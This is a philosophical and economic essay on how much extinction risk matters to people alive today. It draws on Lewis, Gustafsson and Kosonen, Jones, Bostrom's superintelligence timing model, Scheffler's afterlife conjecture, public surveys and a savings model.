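In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on preventing biological catastrophes, asked what a donor would get for her money. He assumes a world population of 7.6 billion, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total. This total is a little low, because people who have already reached 38 tend to live past 70.5.

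He assumes an extinction risk of 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and supposes that spending $1 billion in a given year removes a hundredth of that year's risk. In his model this saves about 330,000 years of life. Each year of life saved costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with an average of $9,200. The average is higher than $1 billion divided by 330,000 because the model includes cases in which the money achieves very little and each year saved is extremely expensive.

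Gregory Lewis considers reducing extinction risk a good use of money at $9,200 per extra year of life, because rich countries' health systems often pay more than that. The best global health charities are much more cost-effective. If $4,000 of bednets saves a child who goes on to live sixty years, each year costs less than $70. Lewis thinks people should be suspicious of a calculation that makes reducing extinction risk the best use of money on every moral view.

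But his risk estimate is much lower than most estimates for AI. At 10% a decade, the yearly risk is about a hundred times his figure. If $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, a year of life would cost around $100, close to what it costs with bednets. Someone who gives future people no weight could then reasonably choose either cause. Gregory Lewis argues more generally that people with person-affecting views should look into the facts before they dismiss the problem.

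People who make this case also have to decide whose lives count. If only people alive in 2026 matter, preventing an extinction in 2036 is worth less than preventing one this year, because some of them will have died by then and the children born in the meantime don't count. Another version counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. Planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer would then be wrong because of the people it would kill, even though none of them is alive yet. The first version gives a much shorter horizon, and would make protecting a baby due next spring oddly unimportant.

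### If people could live for centuries

All these calculations assume that people alive today have a few decades to lose. If medicine could stop ageing, they could have centuries. In *Prudential Longtermism*, the philosophers Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of this could give a person selfish reasons to care about the far future. Prudential longtermism holds for a person if what we do now affects her expected wellbeing mainly through its effects more than a hundred years from now.

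In its weak form, this requires only that she can expect more years of life after the next century than during it. Suppose a treatment kept her yearly risk of death at 0.13%, the level of an American aged thirty. She would live another 770 years on average, with about 94 of them in the next century and 676 later. Without the treatment, she has about 50 years left. If q is the chance that the treatment works for her, most of her expected years lie beyond the next century when

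676q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

which is true if q is above 8%. Many people would think 8% too high for a cure for ageing that arrives in time for them, but someone who expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might think it low.

The 770-year figure ignores the risk of extinction. If that risk stayed at one in six per century, her life expectancy with the treatment would fall to about 320 years, and the threshold would rise from 8% to about 24%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, she could expect to live more years within the next century than after it, even if a cure for ageing were guaranteed. So the case for prudential longtermism, like the case for strong longtermism, is strongest if the danger is temporary.

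The strong form requires at least 10,000 times as many expected years of life after the next century as during it. A cure for ageing wouldn't provide that many, because accidents would still kill nearly everyone far too soon. Gustafsson and Kosonen then consider uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and simulating it on a computer. A single simulation might run for a very long time, but it would gradually lose that person's memories. If what matters in survival is memory and other mental links, and the simulation lost even a small fraction of them each year, its distant future would be worth little to the person who was uploaded.

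They find a better argument in simulated copies of a person. Suppose one copy of her would live for four good years. Adding a second that would live for one good year seems no worse for her. If both instead live for three years, she loses one year and gains two, which looks better still. Two three-year copies must therefore be better for her than one four-year copy. Repeating such steps makes a vast number of copies enormously valuable to her. Even a small chance of having that many copies could then outweigh everything that might happen in her ordinary life.

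This argument works only if the simulations are conscious and she cares about every copy as she cares about herself. It also implies that she should prefer a huge number of copies with barely tolerable lives to a few with wonderful ones. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this, but anyone who finds it absurd has good reason to doubt that the value of the copies' lives adds up in this way. The argument also faces the problem of fanaticism. The case for anti-ageing avoids these assumptions and problems, so it is more convincing.

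Even so, the thirty-year-old has little selfish reason to work on extinction risk. With an 8% chance of a cure for ageing, a career that reduced the risk by one in a million would add about an hour to her life on average, compared with 26 minutes without that chance. The possibility of very long lives matters more for government policy, because a policy can change everyone's chances at once.

The interests of people alive today do not always favour caution, however. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that someone who hopes for a very long life should be willing to accept more existential risk from AI than other longtermists would, because fast progress makes life extension more likely to arrive before she dies.

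### How much risk would be worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) studies how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss worth about 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so society should continue. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, and the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

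How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this, the curvature of utility, with γ, which plays the same role as η in Ramsey's savings problem. When γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not start at all, even when γ is 1.

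Jones made up the yearly risks, so in his second model he simplifies the problem and calculates the highest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting for a given benefit. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, lives twice as long |
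|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The most surprising number is the 7.1% for unlimited wealth. When γ is 2, a year at today's standard of living is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of money can raise that above 7. Someone with no other hope of getting richer would therefore accept at most a one in seven risk of death for unlimited wealth. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

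Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, on top of the 1% yearly chance of dying, so a person's remaining life is worth 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 67, and she would accept up to a 25% risk of death for that gain even if she got no richer. This is why the figures that assume longer lives are so similar when γ is 2 or 3.

Jones also counts people born later, but the figures in the table would be the same for people alive today if they had a pure time preference of 1%. With less discounting, the acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, because there is more to lose, but rises above 90% if AI also lengthens lives. In a simpler example without discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan is worth up to a 50% risk.

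Jones's model compares using AI with never getting its benefits, so it doesn't show that people who care about future generations should gamble on AI. Slower medical research might double lifespans by 2200, and in that case people born later would gain nothing from a gamble today. People alive now would miss out on those longer lives, so the argument for taking the risk rests on their interests.

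The model also assumes that neither waiting nor spending money can make AI safer. Yet spending seems worthwhile on Jones's own figures. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000, or two and a half years of her consumption, to remove a 1% risk of extinction. She would pay it out of concern for her own life, so a society of people like her should spend heavily on safety before it stops AI or gambles on it.

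In Jones's model, poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption does them more good. A 10% chance of extinction is also no worse in the model than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same 10% risk. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse. A strong longtermist certainly would, but someone who cares only about people alive today might agree if she doesn't want her whole family to die together.

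### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom argued in 2003 that humanity should be willing to wait millions of years for a slightly better chance of settling space safely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) leaves future generations out and reaches a very different conclusion. It compares humanity to a patient who will die without a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure what kills them.

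He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. They would then live for about 1,400 more years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The result also depends on caring about the distant future as much as about next year. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

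Society can also delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, which saves two people in every hundred on average. But about 2.5% of people die of other causes in an average year, including two of the eighty who would have survived a launch today. So at this level of risk, waiting makes little difference. The table applies Bostrom's formula to other cases.

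| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When safety work is slow, waiting for it gains little, so in the model it is best to launch even at a 50% risk. In the middle column, society should always launch once the risk is down to 19%. These alarming numbers follow directly from the assumption that a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as the life people already have.

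In Bostrom's analysis, discounting later years lengthens the wait before launch, as does assuming that people value their tenth century less than their next decade. That assumption fits the fact that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. A better quality of life after the launch usually shortens the wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. If tests can show whether the system is dangerous, the length of the pause should depend on the results. If effective anti-ageing treatments were coming without superintelligence, it could make sense to wait fifty years.

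The average also doesn't show the conflict between age groups. The thirty-year-old has about a 90% chance of reaching sixty, so she loses little by waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the table is 9.4 years, which gives her roughly an 80% chance of being alive after the launch. If society waits thirty years, the risk falls to 2%, and her chance rises to about 88%. A man of eighty would almost certainly die during a thirty-year wait. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

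In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He is older than the average person in Bostrom's model, so he isn't objecting simply because he is young enough to wait.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper accepts the calculation but says it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it as vague support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse this way of judging outcomes, and that he wanted to examine one part of a complicated question at a time. The paper makes no policy recommendation, and it lists many ways a pause could go wrong, for example by moving development to less careful countries or by becoming permanent.

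This reply is fair to the paper, but the comparison with surgery still leaves out consent. A patient who accepts a 19% risk of dying in surgery is deciding for herself, whereas here a few companies or governments would decide for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Someone who cares about living people has reason to care about their right to decide as well as their life expectancy. The most important number in the table, how fast safety research lowers the risk, is also unknown.

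### Where the two concerns agree and where they part

People who care only about the living and people who care mainly about the future should both support cheap measures against dangers in the next few decades, such as monitoring for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley think that a government that funded everything that passed an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist government would. That is plausible while governments spend so little on these risks, since people with either view would fund the best projects first.

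A strong longtermist government would keep spending on risk reduction even after it had funded every project that passes a cost-benefit test, and might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny further reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters in a democracy would not accept this. They want longtermists to follow the cost-benefit test in politics and to persuade people to pay voluntarily for anything more.

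Refuges are the main example of a measure that is worth much less if only people alive today count. A sealed colony deep underground could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe, but it would save only a few thousand of the people now living. That makes it a poor use of money for someone who counts only the living, though it could be one of the best for Parfit, who thought it far worse to lose everyone than to lose 99% of people. The two views also differ on the value of preventing dangers more than a century away, unless people alive now can expect to live that long.

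The disagreement about AI is sharper because each side may want what the other fears. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to gamble more. Bostrom's formula shows why. About 2.5% of the people alive today die with each year of waiting, while for humanity as a whole the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys it first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%. People who count only the living would launch 28 years earlier, at a risk of 19%.

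The thirty-year-old would be 68 by the later date. She might prefer it to the earlier one even on purely selfish grounds, because she would probably still be alive and the launch would be much safer. Her parents probably would not prefer it, since they are less likely to live that long.

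## The case that present lives depend on humanity having a future

Suppose everyone became infertile tomorrow, but everyone now alive still lived to a comfortable old age. Gregory Lewis's calculation totals the years of life that extinction would take from the living, which here would be zero. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *The Afterlife* (2012) that the living would still lose a great deal, because much of what they do and care about depends on other people coming after them. *The Afterlife* is a pair of lectures that became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Scheffler, who doesn't believe in a personal afterlife, uses the word to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

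### Two imagined endings

In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, and thirty days after your death an asteroid destroys the Earth. The asteroid doesn't shorten your life, but Scheffler thinks most people would still be deeply dismayed. One obvious reason is that everyone they love who outlives them would die suddenly, and often young.

To remove that part, Scheffler uses the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no child has been born for more than 25 years and humanity is slowly dying out. Nobody has to die early, and there are no particular future people to mourn. In the novel, apathy spreads so far that the British government opens pornography shops to keep up people's interest in sex. Scheffler finds the general picture believable, but admits that any such prediction is speculative.

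Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to engage in them, and care about them less. He compares this with how calmly people accept that everyone now alive will soon be dead. World leaders hold no crisis meetings about it, and most people who expect no life after death carry on happily. He concludes that, in one respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival, because we can fill our lives with things we value while knowing that we will die, but would find this much harder if we knew that humanity was about to end.

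Scheffler considers two simpler explanations. One is that James's characters are suffering mainly from shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. The other is that the characters dread growing old with nobody to nurse them. He replies by imagining that robots would look after the last people well, and still can't believe that those people would face the end as calmly as we face our own deaths. Both replies rest on his intuition, so a reader who doesn't share it has little reason to accept them.

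### How different activities would fare

Scheffler doesn't think that everything would lose its value, and he is more confident about some activities than others.

| Activity | If humanity had no future | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | Would lose most of its value | A cure may take decades, and its benefits go to many people over a long time |
| Building or reforming institutions | Would lose much of its value | The benefits come mostly later |
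| Keeping up a tradition | Would lose much of its value | Part of the point is that the tradition outlasts its members |
| Having and raising children | Few people would start, in the doomsday scenario | The children would die within thirty days of their parent |
| Music, literature and scholarship | Unclear | Audiences would soon disappear, but the work may be worthwhile in itself |
| Friendship | Would probably keep its value | Friends would be a comfort, though they might lose the interests they share |
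| Relief from severe pain | Would keep its value | Pain is just as bad in the last generation |

The loss is easiest to explain for cancer research, because humanity would die out before anyone found a cure. Scheffler is interested in the fact that researchers happily work towards a cure they never expect to see, even though the same work would be pointless if everyone were going to die before it succeeded.

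Scheffler is much less sure about music. A cellist in the last generation could still play for her friends, who could still enjoy it. But in the most speculative part of his case, he suggests that people may think of a good life as one with a place in a chain of generations, so that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might offer less if that chain were ending.

### Concern that starts from attachment

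In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he asks what reasons people have to care about those who will come later. Many philosophers answer with a duty of benevolence, which in its utilitarian form tells us to make the total of wellbeing as large as possible. He offers four other reasons:

- Love: many people care about humanity itself and would hate to see it end.
- Interest: people want to lead worthwhile lives, and the value of many of their activities depends on someone coming afterwards.
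- Valuation: to value a language or a kind of music is partly to want it to last.
- Reciprocity: future people help to give present lives their value, so, as Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, explains, we have reason to give them something of value in return.

All four of Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to continue start from things people already care about. He calls this outlook conservative, though not in the political sense. People become attached to particular things that exist, and they can't be attached in the same way to children nobody has conceived or symphonies nobody has written. They want humanity to continue partly for the sake of what they already love, and they can want this without first deciding whether a world with 10^14 extra happy people is better than one without them.

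The outlook also bears on who should come next. Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimates of future lives include conscious digital minds. Scheffler thinks a new species of nonhuman persons might be some consolation if humanity died out, but he doubts it would seem as good as our own survival.

In her review of the later book, Greaves objects that some of these "reasons" only describe what people care about, without showing that they ought to care about it. She also thinks it would be somewhat grotesque to put much weight on how future people improve our own lives when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. This second objection has less force for someone who sees no loss in the absence of happy people. Scheffler also rejects the selfish reading, saying that we have an interest in humanity's survival partly because it already matters to us. But, as Greaves points out, the reason from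 interest then adds little to the reasons from love and valuation.

### Weighing the present against the future

If Scheffler is right, part of people's present wellbeing consists in taking part in something they expect to last. Preventing extinction then protects something the living already have, and we leave that out if we count only the years of life they would lose.

The omission could be large. By Gregory Lewis's figures, people alive today have about 247 billion years of life left in total. If universal infertility made each of those years a tenth less worth living, the loss would equal about 25 billion years of life, or the deaths of 760 million people of average age. The tenth is an invented figure, but even a hundredth would equal 76 million deaths. Someone with a person-affecting view could therefore call a painless extinction a disaster, because it would be worse for people who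 exist.

The thirty-year-old still can't give the same $2,000 to both bednets and a group that reduces extinction risk, and a child who dies of malaria gets nothing from humanity's long future. But if the thirty-year-old gives to reduce the risk, she also helps people alive today in a way that goes beyond making them less likely to die.

It is harder to say how far ahead this concern reaches. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review in 2014, points out that each person may need humanity to last only a few generations after her death, in which case this concern would give her no reason to prevent a disaster in the year 3000. He also reports that two of Scheffler's commentators, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, think the scenarios reveal self-regarding reasons to want humanity to survive, rather than surprising unselfishness.

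Scheffler largely accepts this, and says his point is mainly about how much we depend on future people. He would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only person on Earth, but chiefly because he sees almost no value in a life alone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a better test, in which you choose between dying early and having humanity survive, or living to old age and having humanity perish when you do. Anyone who would still choose to die early can't be doing so to avoid loneliness.

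### Whether value would survive

Hiller (2023) reports in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that Wolf thinks people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their lives. Altshuler adds that Wolf expects personal relationships might even become more important, and that Frankfurt defends the value of friendship and art. Someone in the last generation who comforts a frightened neighbour does as much good as anyone doing so today. A cancer researcher could turn to pain relief, which the last generation would badly need. Many people would have to change what they do, but they would still have worthwhile things to do.

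As Altshuler notes, Scheffler grants that plenty of activities might keep their value, so the two sides disagree mostly about how many would and how much value they would keep. Wolf gives good reason to think that the last generation could have lives worth living, but those lives could still be much poorer than ours.

A deeper doubt is whether a prediction about feelings can show what is valuable. Scheffler separates the claim that things would stop mattering to us if we lost confidence in humanity's future from the claim that they would actually lose their value. To connect the two, he imagines a drug that makes people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity will continue. Before taking it, they wouldn't expect the drug to make their work valuable again. If so, they think the value of their work depends on humanity actually having a future, not just on their believing it does.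 Scheffler admits that they could be wrong. People with depression also lose confidence in the value of what they do, but we don't conclude from this that it has no value.

We can ask, for each activity, whether anything besides people's mood would explain the loss. The answer is clearly yes for cancer research. Scheffler also imagines a historian who gives up his planned research on Bulgarian military history. Scheffler is tempted to say that the historian has learned something about what makes research valuable, but he sees the appeal of the opposite view.

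According to Altshuler, the French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir thought that whatever we complete is only a starting point for other people, so a project stays meaningful only if others can take it up. This explanation would cover the historian, and it fits a bridge or a history book better than a meal with friends. But even the book would have some readers for as long as the last generation lived.

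Scheffler also thinks people's dismay suggests that they care about more than experiences, and that they don't judge extinction simply by adding up its good and bad consequences. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that someone who cared only about experiences could be just as dismayed by what the last generation would go through. Cholbi adds that people deciding whether to reverse a fall in population would surely ask how well the extra people would live.

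### Hiller's apples and oranges

Hiller disputes the claim that future strangers matter more to us than our own survival. His example is a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110 to her, having only one kind is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because she will die. Whichever kind she loses first seems to be worth 10, and the other seems to be worth 100. These values depend on the order of the losses, so they can't show which fruit matters more.

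The infertility scenario also combines two losses, because everyone now alive dies and nobody replaces them. We already know that we will die, so the absence of future people seems like the whole catastrophe. Hiller would instead ask people to choose between living indefinitely with no successors and living a normal span with successors. He suspects that many, perhaps most, would choose to live indefinitely, but he calls this an armchair guess and wants philosophers to study the question with social scientists.

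His objection seriously weakens the claim about what matters more, but it does much less damage to the afterlife conjecture itself. Almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century, so they depend on successors as a traveller whose apples have gone bad depends on her oranges. Hiller replies that if people care less about the future at a deeper level, they shouldn't be very motivated to help it. But the traveller has good reason to protect her oranges, even if she would have preferred the apples. People who expect medicine or AI to keep them alive for centuries have the most reason to disagree, since they may need successors less.

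Johnston also wants a fairer test, because Scheffler describes the end of humanity vividly and mentions the deaths of our loved ones only in passing. In one of Johnston's cases, everyone you love is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have all died naturally. Future strangers would far outnumber your loved ones, so he also tries a case in which the people close to you make up half of humanity, and he doesn't know how he would choose.

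### Humanity will end eventually

Johnston's best-known objection starts from the fact that humanity is doomed whatever happens, because the universe will one day be unable to support anything recognisably human. Suppose that people can live valuable lives only if some later people do too. The last generation has no successors, so its members' lives aren't valuable. Then neither are the lives of the generation before it, and so on back to the first humans, so nobody's life would ever have had value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return depends on later investors.

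Scheffler requires only that humanity have a future, and doesn't say that it must be a good one. Johnston doubts that this is enough, because he would find a future of Mafia families fighting across the galaxy as demoralising as no future at all. He concludes that a lot of value doesn't depend on the future. The joy of eating, talking, making love, playing games and listening to music is legitimate whatever happens later.

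His argument refutes the claim that all value depends on later generations, but not the claim that some of it does. Suppose each generation's lives have a value of 1 on their own, plus half the value of the next generation's lives. The last generation's lives have a value of 1, the one before it 1.5, and the one before that 1.75. A generation with ten more to come has 1.999, and no generation can exceed 2. In this example, nobody's life is worthless, and the end of humanity in a billion years takes almost no value from our lives. If humanity ended with the present generation, our lives would lose half their value. The choice of one half is arbitrary, but any smaller fraction gives the same pattern.

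This also fits the way most people react. In the film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler says people need humanity to last for a long and healthy period, not for ever, and suspects we don't know how to think about billions of years. C. S. Lewis used the certain end of all life to calm fears of the bomb, but on these figures the timing matters a great deal if the end is close.

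By the same arithmetic, people alive now have almost no stake in whether humanity lasts for ten generations or ten thousand. Anyone who thinks the difference is enormous, as Parfit did, needs a reason other than the value that later people add to present lives.

### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Some participants, chosen at random, got a different version of the question. The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

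| Version of the question | Britain: 80% to 100% is the greater difference | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people given the basic version thought the deaths of the first 80% made the greater difference. But 24 of 28 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk chose the deaths of the last 20%.

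The sterility version is closest to James's novel. Even though nobody dies in it, fewer than half of the British participants and under a third of the Americans thought that losing humanity's whole future made the greater difference. In the American sample, the gap between this version and the basic one could be due to chance. These results give less support than Scheffler might have hoped to the idea that everyone secretly depends on humanity's future. But making 80% of people sterile is already a terrible harm to those who want children, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether their own work would lose its point.

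The reminder more than doubled the British figure. This fits Scheffler's idea that people overlook how much they depend on the future because they take it for granted, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people give more weight to whatever a question mentions. The promise of a wonderful future made a further difference, so participants apparently cared how good the future would be as well as whether there was one, which supports Cholbi and Johnston.

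A newer paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), found a good deal of indifference. Its studies asked 579 people, in two American samples and one Chinese sample, about extinction within roughly a century. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called it bad, 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. One of the reasons people endorsed most strongly for calling it bad was that all human progress would be lost, which is close to Scheffler's idea that people want what they value to last.

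When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind law and order. This is consistent with Scheffler's claim that people may depend on humanity's survival without being very motivated to protect it. But it suggests that showing people this dependence would have to change their priorities a lot before it changed policy.

### When extinction is only probable

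Humanity's end is certain in both of Scheffler's scenarios, but the thirty-year-old faces only a risk of it. The effect of that risk on a project with a distant goal is easy to calculate. Suppose her research will produce a cure in twenty years, which will save the same number of people every year for as long as humanity lasts. If the risk of extinction is a steady 10% a decade, humanity has an 81% chance of lasting until the cure arrives, and the expected benefit lasts about 77 years. At 50% a decade, the chance is 25% and the expected benefit lasts less than four years. If there is instead a 50% risk over the next decade and none afterward, the research keeps half the value it would have without the risk.

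It is less clear how a risk of extinction affects activities that depend on a sense of belonging to something that will last. Scheffler writes of "confidence" in humanity's future and of taking it for granted. If people need to feel secure, even a 10% risk might do a lot of harm. But if the value of their work depends on whether humanity actually survives, a 10% risk is one more way the work could fail. Medical researchers and political reformers already accept much worse odds without finding their work meaningless.

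Altshuler reports that in 1961 the political thinker Hans Morgenthau argued that the mere possibility of nuclear war changed the meaning of life and death. People who don't believe in personal immortality hope to live on through their works, and a nuclear war could destroy both the works and everyone who might remember them. Morgenthau wrote because he thought Americans were taking the danger too lightly. In the 65 years since, people have kept founding universities and writing symphonies under the same threat, which is some evidence that they don't need certainty about the future.

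Estimates of extinction risk are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate for roughly the next century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. Most of these people presumably still saw a point in their jobs and hobbies, though the researchers didn't ask. The estimates may also not reflect firm beliefs. In another experiment, Americans who first had 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing probabilities against stakes gave a median of 5%, compared with 12% among those without it.

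A risk also differs from a certainty because people can do something about it. James's characters believe that nothing will bring children back, and many of them sink into apathy, but Soares has made preventing extinction his career. Scheffler sees humanity's survival as a welcome opportunity, because people can help humanity outlive them but can't survive their own deaths. Helping humanity survive is itself a long project, and the value of many others depends on its success.

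This is little comfort to someone as sure of extinction within ten years as Bloom's professor. If he is right, almost any project that needs twenty years will fail. He would be left mostly with the things that Wolf and Johnston expect to keep their value, such as friendship, music and helping people in distress.

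## How much extinction risk should change saving, education and having children

The thirty-year-old has to decide how much of her salary to put into a pension, whether or not her work would be pointless if humanity were dying out. A simple economic model shows how much a risk of extinction should change that decision. Education and children need different reasoning, because she can't get back a year spent studying and a child has their own interests.

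### A model of saving for retirement

Suppose her life has two periods of equal length. She earns money only in the first, and in the second, which she reaches with probability p, she lives on what she has saved. Her wellbeing in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so a 10% rise in spending does her the same good whether she is rich or poor. She has no pure time preference and nobody to leave money to. If her income is 1 and she saves a share s of it, she wants the s that gives the highest value of

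ln(1 − s) + p ln(s)

Saving slightly more costs her 1/(1 − s) in wellbeing now and brings her p/s later, on average. At the best level of saving the two are equal, which gives

s = p / (1 + p)

She should save 50% of her income if she is certain to reach retirement, 47% if her probability of reaching it, p, is 0.9, 33% if p is 0.5 and 9% if p is 0.1. The interest rate makes no difference in this version, because it adds the same amount to her later wellbeing however much she saves.

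Saving falls more slowly than the chance of needing it. When p is 0.5, she spends two-thirds of her income now and saves the other third for retirement. A dollar would do her twice as much good then as it does today, which exactly offsets the 50% chance that she never reaches retirement.

The 50% figure is high because retirement in the model lasts as long as a career, so the proportional changes in saving are more useful than the levels. With a retirement half as long, she would save 33% if she were certain to reach it and 20% if p were 0.5.

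Ordinary mortality already lowers her p to about 0.9, so she should save 47% even without extinction risk. An extinction risk of one in six per century lowers this to 46%. A risk of 10% a decade lowers it to 40%, about a sixth less than without extinction risk, and a risk of 50% a decade lowers it to 10%. At the risk levels that most surveyed experts give, she can therefore save almost as if the danger did not exist, but she can't at Soares's level.

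David Denkenberger, an engineer who works on how to feed people after a global catastrophe, proposed a quicker rule. A person estimates the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before she plans to retire, and saves that fraction of what she would save in a normal world. If the chance is 50%, she saves half as much, which in this model is 25% of her income instead of 33%.

The rule cuts saving more than the model does because it ignores how poor she would be if she turned out to need the money. At 25%, she would have a third as much to spend in retirement as she has now. A dollar would do her three times as much good then, and she has a 50% chance of reaching that retirement, so she would gain by saving more. Denkenberger's early calculations also supported saving somewhat more than his rule allows. He kept the rule because people are more likely to use something simple, and because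 his intended readers are mostly young enough to adjust their saving later.

The model overstates how much she should save because it leaves out the state pension that most people in rich countries can expect. With logarithmic utility, having nothing to live on is infinitely bad, so without a pension she always saves something, however small p is. If a pension would replace 20% of her income, the best share to save becomes (p − 0.2)/(1 + p). She then saves 40% when she is certain to retire and 20% when p is 0.5, which is exactly the cut that Denkenberger recommends. She stops saving when p falls to 0.2.

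Someone who would find a poor old age especially hard should cut her saving less. In Jones's terms, logarithmic utility has a curvature, γ, of 1. The last column uses a γ of 2, so extra money loses value faster as she gets richer.

| Chance of reaching retirement | Model | Denkenberger's rule | Model with a state pension | Model with γ of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
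| 90% | 47% | 45% | 37% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 0 | 24% |

At a 10% risk, the size of the cut is nearly the same in every column, but at a 90% risk it depends on how bad it would be for her to grow old with very little money, which she can judge better than an economist can.

### If AI arrives and people survive

Denkenberger's rule treats savings as useless in every future with transformative AI, including those in which she is alive. Musk has made the optimistic case for this. He expects AI and robots to end scarcity, though he admitted to being more optimistic than most. In January he told a podcast not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). He was still predicting that money would stop mattering shortly before SpaceX's stock market listing in June (Rogelberg, 2026).

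The prospect of abundance weakens the reason to save, just as the prospect of extinction does. An extra dollar in a saver's pension does her no good if she is dead, and almost none if everyone is already as rich as they could want to be.

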